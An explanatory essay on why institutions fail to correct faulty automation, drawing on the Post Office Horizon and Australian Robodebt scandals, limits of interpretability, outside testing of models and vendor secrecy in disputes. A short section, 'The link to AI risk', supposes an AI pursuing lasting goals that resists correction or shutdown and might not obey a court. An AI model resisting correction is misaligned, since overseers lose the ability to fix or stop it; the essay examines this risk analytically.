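# Would capable AI make institutions better or worse at correcting faulty automation?

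## What does correcting a faulty automated system require?

Governments and companies use automated systems to balance accounts, calculate debts and decide who qualifies for a payment. Some of these systems are faulty, meaning that their outputs are wrong or unlawful often enough to harm the people who rely on them or are judged by them. Faulty systems can run for years. From about 2000, the British Post Office used accounting software called Horizon to hold the people who ran its branches liable for losses that had never happened, and it prosecuted some of them for dishonesty. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's scheme now known as Robodebt demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare debts they did not owe. In both cases, somebody involved had reason to know about the fault before the system went live.

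The trade magazine Computer Weekly ran two opinion pieces about the Horizon scandal, one arguing that more capable AI would make failures like these harder to correct and the other that it would make them easier to correct.

Dan McQuillan, in *AI will create a thousand Post Office scandals*, expects AI to make correction much harder. McQuillan argues that Horizon's bugs came from shoddy testing, while AI's errors come from the way AI works. A model can fail on cases unlike those in its training data, and a language model produces text that is plausible but not necessarily true. Each output depends on millions of internal numbers, so nobody can reliably find out why the model gave a particular answer. Bureaucracies already reduce people to labels and categories and keep them at a distance, and McQuillan thinks AI will let them do so on a larger scale. McQuillan is unimpressed by formal audits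 and credits the people harmed, who organised, with ending both Horizon and Robodebt.

In Computer Weekly's *The Post Office scandal shows how much AI can and must help humans*, by contrast, the chief executive of a translation-software company argues that a capable AI could examine and rule on a dispute like Horizon's in days rather than 25 years. The writer cites the California Innocence Project, whose lawyers use a language model to review and summarise legal documents in cases that would otherwise take hundreds of hours. If a similar organisation had taken up Horizon with such tools, the writer argues, the subpostmasters (the people who run Post Office branches under contract) would not have waited two decades.

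An AI that found a Horizon bug in an afternoon would still have had to report it to Post Office staff who, according to the same piece, "refused to acknowledge that the machine might be wrong". The piece also predicts that employees who check an AI's work will not argue with it, because their jobs are at stake.

Neither piece is a study, and neither writer offers evidence on how successful correction works. They disagree partly because the chief executive is thinking about how fast someone could find the fault, while McQuillan is thinking about whether anyone could prove it and what the institution does then.

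### Four steps

Correction takes four pieces of work, and different people usually do them.

1. Noticing a pattern: someone sees that many people are getting the same kind of wrong result.
2. Tracing it to the system: someone shows that the system produced those results, and that the people who use it or are judged by it did not.
3. Admitting the fault: the institution accepts this and gives up defending the outputs.
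4. Stopping and repairing the harm: the institution stops acting on the outputs, finds everyone affected, including those who never complained, and undoes what it did to them.

This section concerns systemic errors, in which one fault produces the same kind of wrong result in many cases. An appeal, in which one person complains and an official reviews the case, is enough to fix a single mistake. A systemic error is harder even to detect, because each victim sees only their own case. For example, a subpostmaster whose accounts are several hundred pounds short cannot tell whether the cause is a software bug, a dishonest assistant or a miscounted till.

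The steps need not happen in order, and an institution can do part of one while refusing another. It can cancel the debt of anyone who appeals but keep sending the same demand to everyone else. It can fix a bug and never tell the people it harmed. So it isn't enough to ask whether anyone knew about the fault, since people knew about the faults in Horizon and Robodebt very early.

### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon in about September 1999. Fujitsu supplied it through ICL Pathway. The software kept each branch's accounts and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office generally insisted that the subpostmaster cover the shortfall. Bugs sometimes made Horizon show a shortfall when no money was missing.

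Subpostmasters began complaining about the Horizon software almost as soon as it arrived. The Post Office replied that Horizon's figures were reliable, and between 2000 and 2013 it used them to prosecute people in England and Wales, where the law presumes that a computer was working correctly. Across the United Kingdom, courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held many thousands responsible for losses that were not real.

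Those totals come from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, which also examined who knew about the software's faults. Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the roll-out that Horizon could produce false losses and gains. Williams found that a number of Post Office employees, both senior and junior, knew or at least should have known this about the first version, which was in use until 2010. The Post Office nonetheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". His finding about the version introduced in 2010 was stronger, that a number of employees at both companies did know. The inquiry plans to cover the evidence on particular people in the remaining volumes of its report, which are to be published together and had not appeared by November 2026.

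In 2012, under pressure from Members of Parliament, the Post Office hired the forensic investigators Second Sight to look into the complaints. What happened to the firm's two main reports shows that an institution can pay for an investigation and still not correct anything.

The first was Second Sight's *Interim Report into alleged problems with the Horizon system* (2013), which describes a small case where correction went roughly as it should, though slowly. In 2011 a defect put wrong figures into the accounts of 14 branches, and the Post Office did not notice. A year later the defect came back and a subpostmaster reported an unexplained shortfall. The Post Office investigated, found no cause and wrote the money off. Early in 2013 Fujitsu investigated, found the defect and corrected it. The discrepancies totalled £4,486, so nobody had much reason to hide anything, yet noticing and tracing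 the defect still took about two years. Repair was slow too, since it seems that after the first occurrence the Post Office had asked branches to make good amounts that were wrong. The chief executive reasonably hopes that AI would remove this kind of delay.

Another defect had affected 62 branches, which made 76 in all. Yet Second Sight's first preliminary conclusion was that it had "so far found no evidence of system wide (systemic) problems" with the software. The two statements are compatible only if "systemic" means "nearly everywhere", as the 76 were well under one per cent of the Post Office's more than 11,800 branches. On the definition given above, one fault that puts wrong figures into the accounts of 62 branches is a systemic error, even if it affects no others.

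A Post Office official sent the report to senior staff the day before the date on it, and introduced that conclusion as "the good news" in the internal email (Post Office, 2013). The official added that Second Sight had accepted most of the Post Office's suggested changes.

The defence was strong because Horizon did work for most branches most of the time. But it processed over six million transactions a day. If it had got one in a million wrong, to use an illustrative figure, most subpostmasters would have had no complaint, yet the software would still have produced about 2,000 false entries a year, each leaving someone with a shortfall.

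By April 2015 Second Sight (2015) had analysed 150 applications from subpostmasters and was much more critical. It still thought that mistakes at the counter had caused most branch losses, but it concluded that Horizon was not fit for purpose for some users in some circumstances. It also concluded that Fujitsu or the Post Office had been able to alter a branch's records without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office denied. Second Sight could not take this further because the Post Office, after promising unrestricted access to documents, withheld the complete legal files on its prosecutions, with a few exceptions, and most of the 2008 emails that might have settled the question of altered records.

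On 10 March 2015, the day before Second Sight was due to circulate its draft, the Post Office shut down the working group that oversaw the process and gave notice to end Second Sight's contract. It said publicly that the exercise had confirmed "no system-wide problems with our computer system", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office ends working group for IT system investigation*. It denied that it intended to suppress the report and said it would give it to the applicants and their advisers. But it did not publish the report on its website, and according to Post Office Scandal's *Second Sight’s final report*, it issued a rebuttal and tried to keep the report from the government, its shareholder.

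The Post Office learned so little from complaints partly because its contract with subpostmasters stated that its investigators enquired only into matters where they suspected a crime. A subpostmaster who reported an unexplained shortfall could therefore expect either limited help or a criminal investigation. Second Sight found that the investigators tended to look for evidence to support a charge of false accounting, and in many cases never established what had caused the loss. It also pointed out that the Post Office had little incentive to make its systems better at preventing errors, because subpostmasters bore the losses.

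The correction of Horizon therefore stalled at admission. Subpostmasters had noticed a problem within months, and some people at Fujitsu had traced false figures to the software before the first branch used it. People outside the two companies could not finish tracing the fault because the Post Office held the files. Forcing an admission took a lawsuit by about 555 claimants and two judgments in 2019, in which Mr Justice Fraser accepted their main contentions.

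### Robodebt

Robodebt is the clearer case because its fault was simple. Australians on income support had to report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office held a separate record of their annual earnings. Officials at the Department of Human Services proposed to compare the two records automatically and recover any overpayment.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the system took a person's yearly income from tax office records, averaged it over the year's fortnights, and compared the average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported and invited them to prove otherwise. If they failed to, the department demanded repayment.

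This gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But suppose a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits, earning nothing. The tax office has only the total, A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The person truthfully reported zero earnings while on benefits, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, or A$13,000 in total.

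The size of the debt this creates depends on the benefit's rules. In an example with invented round figures, the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. Someone who earned A$1,000 in a fortnight would be entitled to only A$200. If the system wrongly attributes that income to a person who was paid the full A$600, it calculates an overpayment of A$400. Over 13 fortnights, a person who owes nothing gets a demand for A$5,200.

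The arithmetic is correct, but a yearly total is consistent with many patterns of fortnightly income and doesn't show which one occurred. Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, adds that the departments already held data showing that many recipients did not have stable incomes. The method also reversed the burden of proof. An average is not evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight, so the department had no proof of a debt, but it left recipients to disprove one, in some cases for earnings going back to 2010–11.

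In 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal difficulty. The committee approved it, and the scheme began later that year. By the end of 2016 it was drawing public criticism. After that, two bodies outside the departments had a real chance to stop it.

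One was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which at the time reviewed individual government decisions. Carney, a law professor and one of the best sources on this case, sat on it. In March 2017 he ruled that raising a debt by averaging was unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. The individual applicants won, but everyone else kept receiving demands. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, explains that the tribunal's first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions. An appeal would have moved the case to a tier where the findings became public, but the department did not appeal.

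Carney was not alone in questioning debts based on averaging. A Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, examined Robodebt in 2022 and 2023 and counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that such a debt was accurate. In another 114 cases, the tribunal accepted averaging but did not consider the law as Carney had.

Carney suggests that this was deliberate, writing that the government "gamed" the review system by not appealing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) reproduces a passage in which the Royal Commission also found that neither department had any system for reviewing the tribunal's decisions and passing important ones up to senior officials. Warnings can be missed when nobody is responsible for looking for them, but that doesn't explain the inaction in 2018. An article by Carney and a further tribunal ruling led the Department of Social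 Services to ask a law firm for advice, and in August the firm's draft stated that averaging was impermissible. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it, and the scheme ran for another year.

The other body was the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. In January 2017, after receiving many complaints, the Ombudsman opened an investigation and asked the Department of Human Services for documents, including legal advice. The department withheld some of them, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

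The Royal Commission found that the investigators received the 2014 advice, an incorrect advice from 2017, and a false explanation that the scheme had changed since 2014. They did not receive the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the explanation was false. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that this was serious corrupt conduct. It made that finding on the balance of probabilities, and concluded that the admissible evidence would not support a criminal prosecution.

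It is hard to know what full disclosure would have changed. Louise Macleod, a former senior assistant ombudsman, saw some of the 2014 emails for the first time at the Royal Commission. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reported her testimony that, with that advice, the office would have called publicly for the government to scrap the scheme. Instead, the Ombudsman's report of April 2017 did not call averaging unlawful, and the department, which had paused the scheme in January to make improvements, restarted it. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good" because it helped those who wanted the scheme to continue deflect criticism, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. It blamed the Ombudsman's office as well as the department, because the office had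 drafted text about legality and left it out of the report.

The same thing had happened with Second Sight's interim report. An outside reviewer who lacked key documents, or had not finished, reported finding no general fault, and the institution then cited that as evidence that the system was sound. A partial review can leave the victims worse off than no review. This risk also applies to AI auditors, since they too will have only the information they are given.

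As with Horizon, correcting Robodebt stalled at the stage of admitting the fault, but with less excuse, because tracing the fault required neither access to source code nor a software expert. In September 2019, while a case was pending in the Federal Court, the Solicitor-General, the government's own senior legal adviser, told it that aspects of the averaging method did not comply with the law. Only then did the government stop averaging. In November 2019 the court found the use of averaging unlawful. In a later case the court observed that the Commonwealth could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions, or by appealing them so that a court could settle the question.

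### The scale of repair

By then, according to Carney, the government had raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. It had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion.

Carney also estimated that only about one in 2,000 of those debts ever came before an independent reviewer. The estimate is based on the tribunal cases that Royal Commission staff identified by going through the files by hand. Adding the 431 and 114 decisions mentioned earlier would put the rate nearer to one in 1,500, which doesn't affect the argument. Nobody knows how many people gave up at the internal review they had to go through first.

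This figure matters for two of the four steps, noticing and repair. A tribunal that sees one case in 2,000, spread across members who sit in private, is badly placed to recognise a pattern, though to the tribunal's credit some of its members did. An institution that corrects only the cases people successfully appeal leaves at least 1,999 out of every 2,000 wrong debts standing. Appeals work for single mistakes, but to repair a systemic error the institution has to find the people who never appealed, and it will not do that until it admits that there are more wrong debts to find.

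Automation's speed makes delay in admitting a fault more harmful. When officials calculated debts by hand, they raised about 20,000 a year, some of them mistaken. The automated scheme raised 20,000 a week, so each week the department put off an admission added about as many new debts as a year of the old system.

The prediction in the chief executive's opinion piece fits noticing a fault and tracing its cause. Software that read every complaint about Horizon might well have spotted the pattern in 2001. But it could not have fixed Robodebt within days, because by 2017 a tribunal member had already written down what was wrong and why, and the department still carried on for two and a half years. McQuillan's opinion piece is more convincing about how institutions behave than about AI's opacity. Opacity may give an institution a better excuse for not correcting a fault, but these institutions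 failed to correct theirs with only poor excuses. Robodebt was about as transparent as an algorithm can be. Anyone who knew the method could check it with a calculator, and that did not save anybody.

Horizon and Robodebt are good evidence of how correction breaks down, but not of how often it does, because they are famous for the failure of correction. Institutions presumably fix a great many faults the way Fujitsu fixed the fault in 14 branches, without newspapers reporting it.

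### The link to AI risk

An automated system that does not resist correction can still go uncorrected if the people running it resist. A familiar argument about the risks of advanced AI holds that a system pursuing lasting goals would have a reason to resist correction, because anyone who alters it or switches it off prevents it from reaching its goal. A system without lasting goals has no such reason, and some people conclude that its failures will be noticed and fixed like ordinary ones. That conclusion also requires the institution running the system to be willing to correct it, and in the cases of Horizon and Robodebt this was false. Horizon was an accounting system and Robodebt was a simple calculation, so neither had any goals. But people withheld files, dismissed investigators, left rulings unappealed and misled an ombudsman, which delayed correction for close to two decades in the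 case of Horizon and about four years in the case of Robodebt. A system that itself resists correction is no less worrying because of these cases, since the Post Office and the Australian government had to obey when a court ordered them to stop, and such a system might not.

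## Are errors in AI models harder to prove than bugs in ordinary software?

It is usually harder to prove that a fault in an AI model caused a particular wrong decision than to prove that a bug in ordinary software did. It can be easier to prove that a model goes wrong too often, if somebody has kept the model and a record of its decisions. Horizon is a good example of what proof looks like when programmers wrote the rules themselves.

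### The Dalmellington bug

Some subpostmasters ran a main branch and an "outreach" branch, which might be a van or a village hall open half a day a week. On 8 October 2015, one of them moved £8,000 in cash from her main branch to her outreach branch at Dalmellington, in Scotland. When she entered the cash there, Horizon recorded it four times. Its records showed that £32,000 had arrived, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

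Fujitsu's *Peak Incident Management System Report* (2015) contains the notes engineers kept as they investigated a software error. On 13 October, Anne Chambers saw in a branch's records that the clerk had pressed Enter four times, and that each press had entered another £8,000. "This should not be possible," she wrote. She tried to reproduce the error the next day and failed. A colleague also failed on the morning of the 15th, but within the hour Chambers reproduced it on a test system by letting the terminal time out partway through logging on. That afternoon, Steven Porter found code that did not clean up properly after a forced log-out. By the next morning, an engineer had reproduced the error, applied a patch and found that the error no longer occurred.

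A month later, Jenkins (2015) explained in *Duplicate Remittances* that two faults had combined. Horizon kept a list of unfinished tasks. If a user abandoned a task that was part of logging on, such as declaring the cash in the till, Horizon eventually logged the user out but left the task on the list. The program for entering cash was supposed to end once that list was empty. Because the old task was still on the list, the program never ended, and each press of Enter recorded the same cash again.

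This is about as good as proof gets, because the engineers could produce the error at will and point to the code responsible. In the real cases they checked, the logs recorded the same sort of log-out shortly before the repeated entries. Each pouch of cash had its own number, so they could also look for other affected branches by searching for pouches that Horizon had recorded more than once. A search of two months of records found four more cases, and one of six months found another four. A longer investigation, going back to 2010, found 112 possible cases.

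Being able to read the code did little good during the five years when nobody suspected it. Jenkins noted that branches seemed to have assumed they had mistyped the amount, and had asked for a correction. Staff had corrected the accounts at the time in 108 of the 112 cases, and Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No 6)*, found no evidence that any subpostmaster had ended up losing money because of this bug. But he also found that neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office had known it was a bug before late 2015, because its effects looked exactly like human error.

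Whether investigators can match an error to the logs also depends on which logs they read. *What went wrong with Horizon*, a Bentham's Gaze review of the trial evidence, describes a 2012 dispute over a £76.09 bill payment. According to the Post Office's management data, the subpostmaster had cancelled the payment. He denied it but paid. Jenkins then checked the fuller audit records and found that he was right.

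### What changes with a learned model

Programmers of a learned model write a training procedure rather than the model's rules. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The result is often an opaque model, meaning that nobody can trace its outputs to rules a person can read, even with access to all its files. When such a model wrongly refuses someone a benefit, every line of code may have run exactly as its programmers intended, and an engineer in Porter's position would find no faulty code. Inspectors who certify software as safe by reading it already struggle with AI for this reason, according to Albiston, Breaux and colleagues in *Report on the Designing Accountable Software Systems Workshop*.

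Errors in a language model are also harder to reproduce. The model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw, so it might refuse a claim on Monday and approve the identical claim on Tuesday. The operator can turn the randomness off, but small differences in how the supplier's computers process requests can still occasionally change the answer. Many of the simpler AI models that score people for risk don't have this problem, because they give the same score every time they process the same data.

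A more serious problem is that the model may no longer exist. Agencies often rent a model that runs on the supplier's computers, and suppliers regularly withdraw old versions. The agency may also have changed its instructions to the model since the decision. If the current version approves a claim that last year's version refused, that proves nothing about the older one. Chambers didn't have this problem because she could run the software that the branches were using.

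It may also be unclear whether the output was wrong. The £32,000 entry was indefensible, but suppose a model gives an honest claimant a 70% chance of committing fraud. Her honesty does not prove the score wrong, because if the model's probabilities are accurate, three in ten people with that score should be honest.

Lord Browne of Ladyton raised a similar concern in January 2024, when the House of Lords debated compensation for subpostmasters. Hansard's *Second Reading (and remaining stages)* (2024) records his warning that a system far more complex than Horizon could produce "more apparently coherent, though equally unjust, outcomes", and that the victims would then have an even more tortuous route to justice. He was right to worry about coherence, because incoherent records can reveal an error. Once Chambers opened the records, she knew something was wrong because they showed one pouch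 of cash arriving four times, which is impossible. If a model wrongly refuses a claim, the record may look the same as it would for a correct refusal.

### What interpretability can show about one decision

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal numbers to find out why it produces its outputs. If they could do this reliably for a single decision, their findings could serve as evidence of an error, as a faulty line of code does in ordinary software.

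*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more realistic attempts. It studied a web-browsing agent built on a small language model. At each step the agent had to choose an action from a list, and about a third of the time it chose one that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that the page did not have. These were indisputably errors, which makes them easier to study than a refusal that may or may not be a mistake.

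The researchers trained a simple detector on the model's internal activity just before it began to write its answer. The detector rated an invalid action as more suspect than a valid one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shifting the model's internal activity in the direction found by training the detector corrected 85% of the errors but made 7% of the valid actions invalid.

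That result would satisfy an engineer who wants fewer errors, but it is much weaker as proof of what caused any one error, because the method lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. The researchers also looked for the parts of the model responsible, much as Porter had looked for the faulty code. The best of their many attempts to adjust those parts corrected only 8.9% of the errors. They established that the list of actions influenced the model's choice, but could not tell which feature of the list had caused a wrong choice.

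*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a common limitation in which researchers find one internal pathway that does contribute to an output but don't know what else contributes.

An explanation used in a dispute also has to hold up when a second expert checks it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this on a small language model from 2019 with a single task. The model had to work out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. Researchers who look for a "circuit", the set of internal connections behind a behaviour, have to make several technical choices. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of options from published work and tried to turn each resulting circuit into the kind of plain statement that a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Fewer than half of the combinations produced a statement. Among those that did, two combinations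 picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

The 73% figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because many of the statements differed over the circuit's size. When Mahale ignored size in the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still disagreed about where in the model the behaviour came from. A lawyer could easily challenge an expert witness if an equally competent colleague had more than a one in four chance of naming a different place. Nobody has shown that the figure would be the same for a large modern model.

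Two of the companies that build the most capable models have become less ambitious about explaining them completely. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* how their team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now puts more work into finding the root causes of specific incidents of misbehaviour.

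In late 2026, an investigator with full access to a model can sometimes show that a warning signal was present inside it when it made a decision, and that changing the signal changes the decision. That is real evidence, but it does not show why the model refused a particular person's claim. The model's own explanation does not settle the matter either, since it may be inaccurate.

### Testing a model from the outside

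There is a good argument that none of this matters much, because people can prove a fault without looking inside the model. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made this argument about discrimination in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018).

Suppose a woman believes that an official refused her claim because of her foreign surname. The official denies it, perhaps sincerely, since people often do not know what swayed them. Nobody can make the official forget the claim and decide it again under a different surname. Her lawyer can look at the official's other decisions, but those claimants will differ from her in many ways besides their surnames.

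If a model refused an applicant, an investigator can resubmit her file with only the surname changed, then do the same with thousands of other files. If foreign surnames bring more refusals, the surnames are the cause, because nothing else was different. Randomness in the model's answers is not much of an obstacle, because the investigator can run each file a hundred times under each name and compare the refusal rates.

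Kleinberg and colleagues add that whoever builds a model must choose what it predicts and which data to train it on. Those choices can leave records a court can examine, whereas an official's habits of mind leave hardly any. They accept that people may be unable to understand the model itself, but note that the human brain is also opaque and, unlike a model, can't be rerun on a slightly different case.

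This seems right, and it may be decisive in a discrimination case, because most of what the woman has to prove is that the surname changed the result. A test that finds no effect is less informative, because her file may still contain other clues to her background, such as the school she went to.

For other faults, the tester must also know the right answer. Imagine that two Australians each earned A$26,000 in a year, spent half the year on benefits and reported no earnings for that half. One earned all the money before going on benefits and owes nothing. The other earned it evenly through the year and concealed half of it. Robodebt would have sent both the same demand. A tester who varied only the timing of the earnings would have seen that the demand stayed the same, but would have had to understand the benefit rules to know that it should have changed.

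Testing of this kind also depends on what the institution has kept. The investigator needs the version of the model that made the decision, the instructions and settings the institution used with it, and the inputs exactly as the model received them, because a claimant's file may have changed since the decision. Even in the Dalmellington case, the easiest records to search went back only 60 days. Lord Browne mentioned a worse example from the Netherlands, where a self-learning algorithm falsely labelled thousands of people who received child benefit as fraudsters. He said officials claimed that they could not access the algorithm's inputs and so could not explain why anyone was under suspicion.

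Finally, the investigator needs permission to run the tests. Whether an affected person has a legal right to have them run is a separate question.

### What many cases can prove together

To run a changed-input test, someone must first suspect a particular input. Often nobody does, and the first evidence of a fault is too many mistakes. The following example is invented.

An agency uses a model to refuse benefit claims. The agency accepts that 4% of the refusals will be wrong, because that was the error rate when it tested the model. Reviewers later check 2,000 refusals by hand and find that 120 were wrong. At a 4% error rate, about 80 would have been wrong.

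Chance alone would make the number of mistakes vary around 80. If the mistakes are independent, the typical size of that variation, called the standard deviation, is the square root of 2,000 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 8.8. The reviewers found 40 more mistakes than expected, or about 4.6 standard deviations. A model with a 4% error rate would produce 120 or more mistakes only about once in 80,000 such reviews.

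A person among the 120 can show that her refusal was wrong, but the agency has already said that 4% of refusals are. If the true rate has risen to 6%, a wrong refusal is only one and a half times as likely as before, so her case is weak evidence that the model is faulty rather than working as promised. Even reviewing 100 refusals would not help much. Reviewers would expect to find four mistakes at the old rate and six at the new one, and a difference that small, about one standard deviation, often arises by chance.

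The calculation is reliable only if the sample is representative. If the reviewers had looked only at people who appealed, they would have found a higher error rate even with a sound model, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The reviewers also need a way to identify wrong refusals without relying on the model. Mistakes may also cluster, for example if one office enters its data badly, and chance could then produce a larger excess than the formula allows for.

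A high error rate does not identify the cause. The model may have got worse, or the agency may have started feeding it bad data. An investigator who has the old version of the model can run the same files through both versions. If only the new version makes the mistakes, that is strong evidence against it. This test does not require understanding how the model works internally.

Nobody can say which 40 of the 120 people would have received the right decision from the old model without making that comparison. This hardly matters for correcting the decisions, since all 120 were entitled to the benefit. It could matter a good deal to someone who is suing for damages and has to show that the fault caused her own loss.

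### Is opacity the main obstacle?

Robodebt was a simple system, but the government was slow to correct it, which suggests that opacity is not the main reason institutions fail to correct faulty automation. AIhub's *the flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) calls the system's harms entirely predictable.

The Post Office's handling of the Dalmellington bug is further evidence, because opacity cannot explain it. Fujitsu, the Post Office's supplier, knew the precise cause by October 2015. In its account of the episode, the *Draft Response*, the Post Office wrote that the issue was "not a technical one" and explained in the same sentence that a code change would stop it happening again. Fujitsu's fix reached branches in January 2016, but Fraser noted that the Post Office did not disclose the bug more widely. When the subpostmasters' case came to trial three years later, the Post Office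 for some time called the fault "an issue" and avoided the word "bug".

Opacity still matters, probably most where the institution will not admit a fault and somebody has to prove it in court. The subpostmasters gave Fraser a list of alleged bugs in Horizon. With the engineers' notes in front of him, he decided whether each one was a bug and whether it had affected branch accounts. People suing over an opaque model might have no such list. They would have to rely on changed-input tests and error rates, and the institution could answer that every system makes some mistakes and that it had always allowed for 80.

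## Can people harmed by a system get the evidence to prove it wrong?

People harmed by a system can often get the evidence to prove it wrong only by suing, and some sue and still don't get it. An error rate may be enough to prove that a model is faulty, and so may a changed-input test, which runs a file through the system again with one detail altered. Both require records that the institution or its supplier holds. A person who contests a decision needs evidence access, the ability to obtain the inputs, outputs and logic behind it, or comparable cases, to test whether it was right. A common obstacle is vendor secrecy, a supplier's refusal to disclose how its system works or performs, usually by claiming this is a trade secret.

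### How vendor secrecy works in a dispute

In the early 2010s, Houston's school district rated its teachers with a statistical program, run by the software company SAS, that estimated how much each of them had raised pupils' test scores. A teacher with a low rating could lose her job. When the teachers' union sued, a federal court noted in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) that SAS refused to disclose its algorithms to the teachers or even to the district, and that the district did not check the ratings. The district therefore could not tell a teacher how her score had been calculated. It had also told teachers that it could not correct one person's rating without paying for the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's.

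The Houston teachers got far enough for the district to settle. Other claimants get stuck because they have to identify a fault before they can get the records that would reveal it. The agency says it doesn't have the system's logic. The supplier has it, but calls it a trade secret and has no contract with the claimant. When she asks a court to order disclosure, the judge wants to know what fault she expects to find, because courts are wary of people who demand documents in the hope that something will turn up. She can't say, because she has seen only her own result. An allegation that the system is unfair is too vague to test, and she would need the records to know whether a testable one, such as that the system counts the same absence twice, was true.

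When the subpostmasters' lawyers asked about Fujitsu's log of known errors in Horizon, the Post Office replied in its written defence that the log was not in its control. The log had thousands of entries, and the subpostmasters' expert relied on it heavily at the trial.

Vendor secrecy is one of several ways to resist a challenge. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 disputes in which people made demands of those who built or used an AI system. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted people's ability to complain, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny by keeping the system opaque, or made small concessions to gain time. The Post Office tried nearly all of these. The researchers advise anyone contesting a system to find out early which companies supplied its parts.

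Getting this evidence is harder with AI, because it is often spread across more companies. Suppose a benefits agency hires a contractor to build a tool that checks claims, and the contractor builds it on a language model rented from an AI developer. The agency has the claimant's file and the tool's answer, the contractor has the instructions it wrote for the model, and the developer has the model and may be the only one that knows exactly when it changed. If the tool starts refusing valid claims, the cause might be a badly scanned form, a careless instruction or a new version of the model, and each organisation can sincerely suspect one of the others. The claimant may need documents from all three, but she deals only with the agency.

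### Loomis and K.W.

Two American rulings from 2016 show how much can depend on whether a court orders disclosure.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in the shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, which rated him a high risk. The supplier, Northpointe, would not reveal how COMPAS weighed its inputs, and Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had produced it.

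In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, but required future reports to warn judges about the program's limits, including the supplier's secrecy about how it works. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers about himself that went into his risk score, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. The argument about checking the answers is weak. A Robodebt debt could be false even when every figure that went into it was correct, because the calculation itself was wrong.

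*K.W. v. Armstrong* began when Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. When people asked how the formula that set their budgets worked, the state told them it was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued on their behalf, and the state had to disclose the formula. According to Richard Eppink, one of the lawyers, officials had thrown out about two-thirds of their historical records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense, and built the formula from the rest. A federal judge ruled that the state's way of setting budgets violated the right to due process.

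The cases differ in other ways too. Loomis was contesting one criminal sentence, which his judge could defend on other grounds. The Idaho claimants were a large group with experienced lawyers, and they were challenging a formula that an expert could read. An opaque model's reasoning would have been harder to work out, even with all its files disclosed. But the Idaho experts found some of the worst problems in the data behind the formula, and an expert can examine an opaque model's training data in the same way if a court orders the supplier to produce it.

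### A study of 168 cases

In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), independent researcher Matthew Stewart tried to find out how often access to evidence accompanies a successful challenge. Stewart collected 168 disputes from 2012 to 2025 in which an algorithm had played a material part in a harmful decision and someone had formally contested it. The disputes came from legal databases, regulators' announcements, journalism and academic surveys, and concerned jobs, credit and insurance, housing, health care, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms.

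Stewart recorded whether the claimants had full, partial or no access to evidence. Full access meant having the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant having the outputs or being able to infer a pattern from aggregate data. A win was a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's formal finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Of the 168 cases, 120 had been resolved.

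| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Claimants with some access to the evidence won 101 of 109 cases, and those without any won 1 of 11. In that one case, California's unemployment agency had locked large numbers of people out of their benefits, and it gave in to public and political pressure.

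Stewart does not claim that access caused the wins. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many people without evidence never appear in the data. A judge may also be more willing to order disclosure when a case already looks strong. Claimants in the sample won 85% of all resolved cases, which suggests their cases were unusually strong. Government agencies, which can often compel disclosure, had access in all 34 of their cases.

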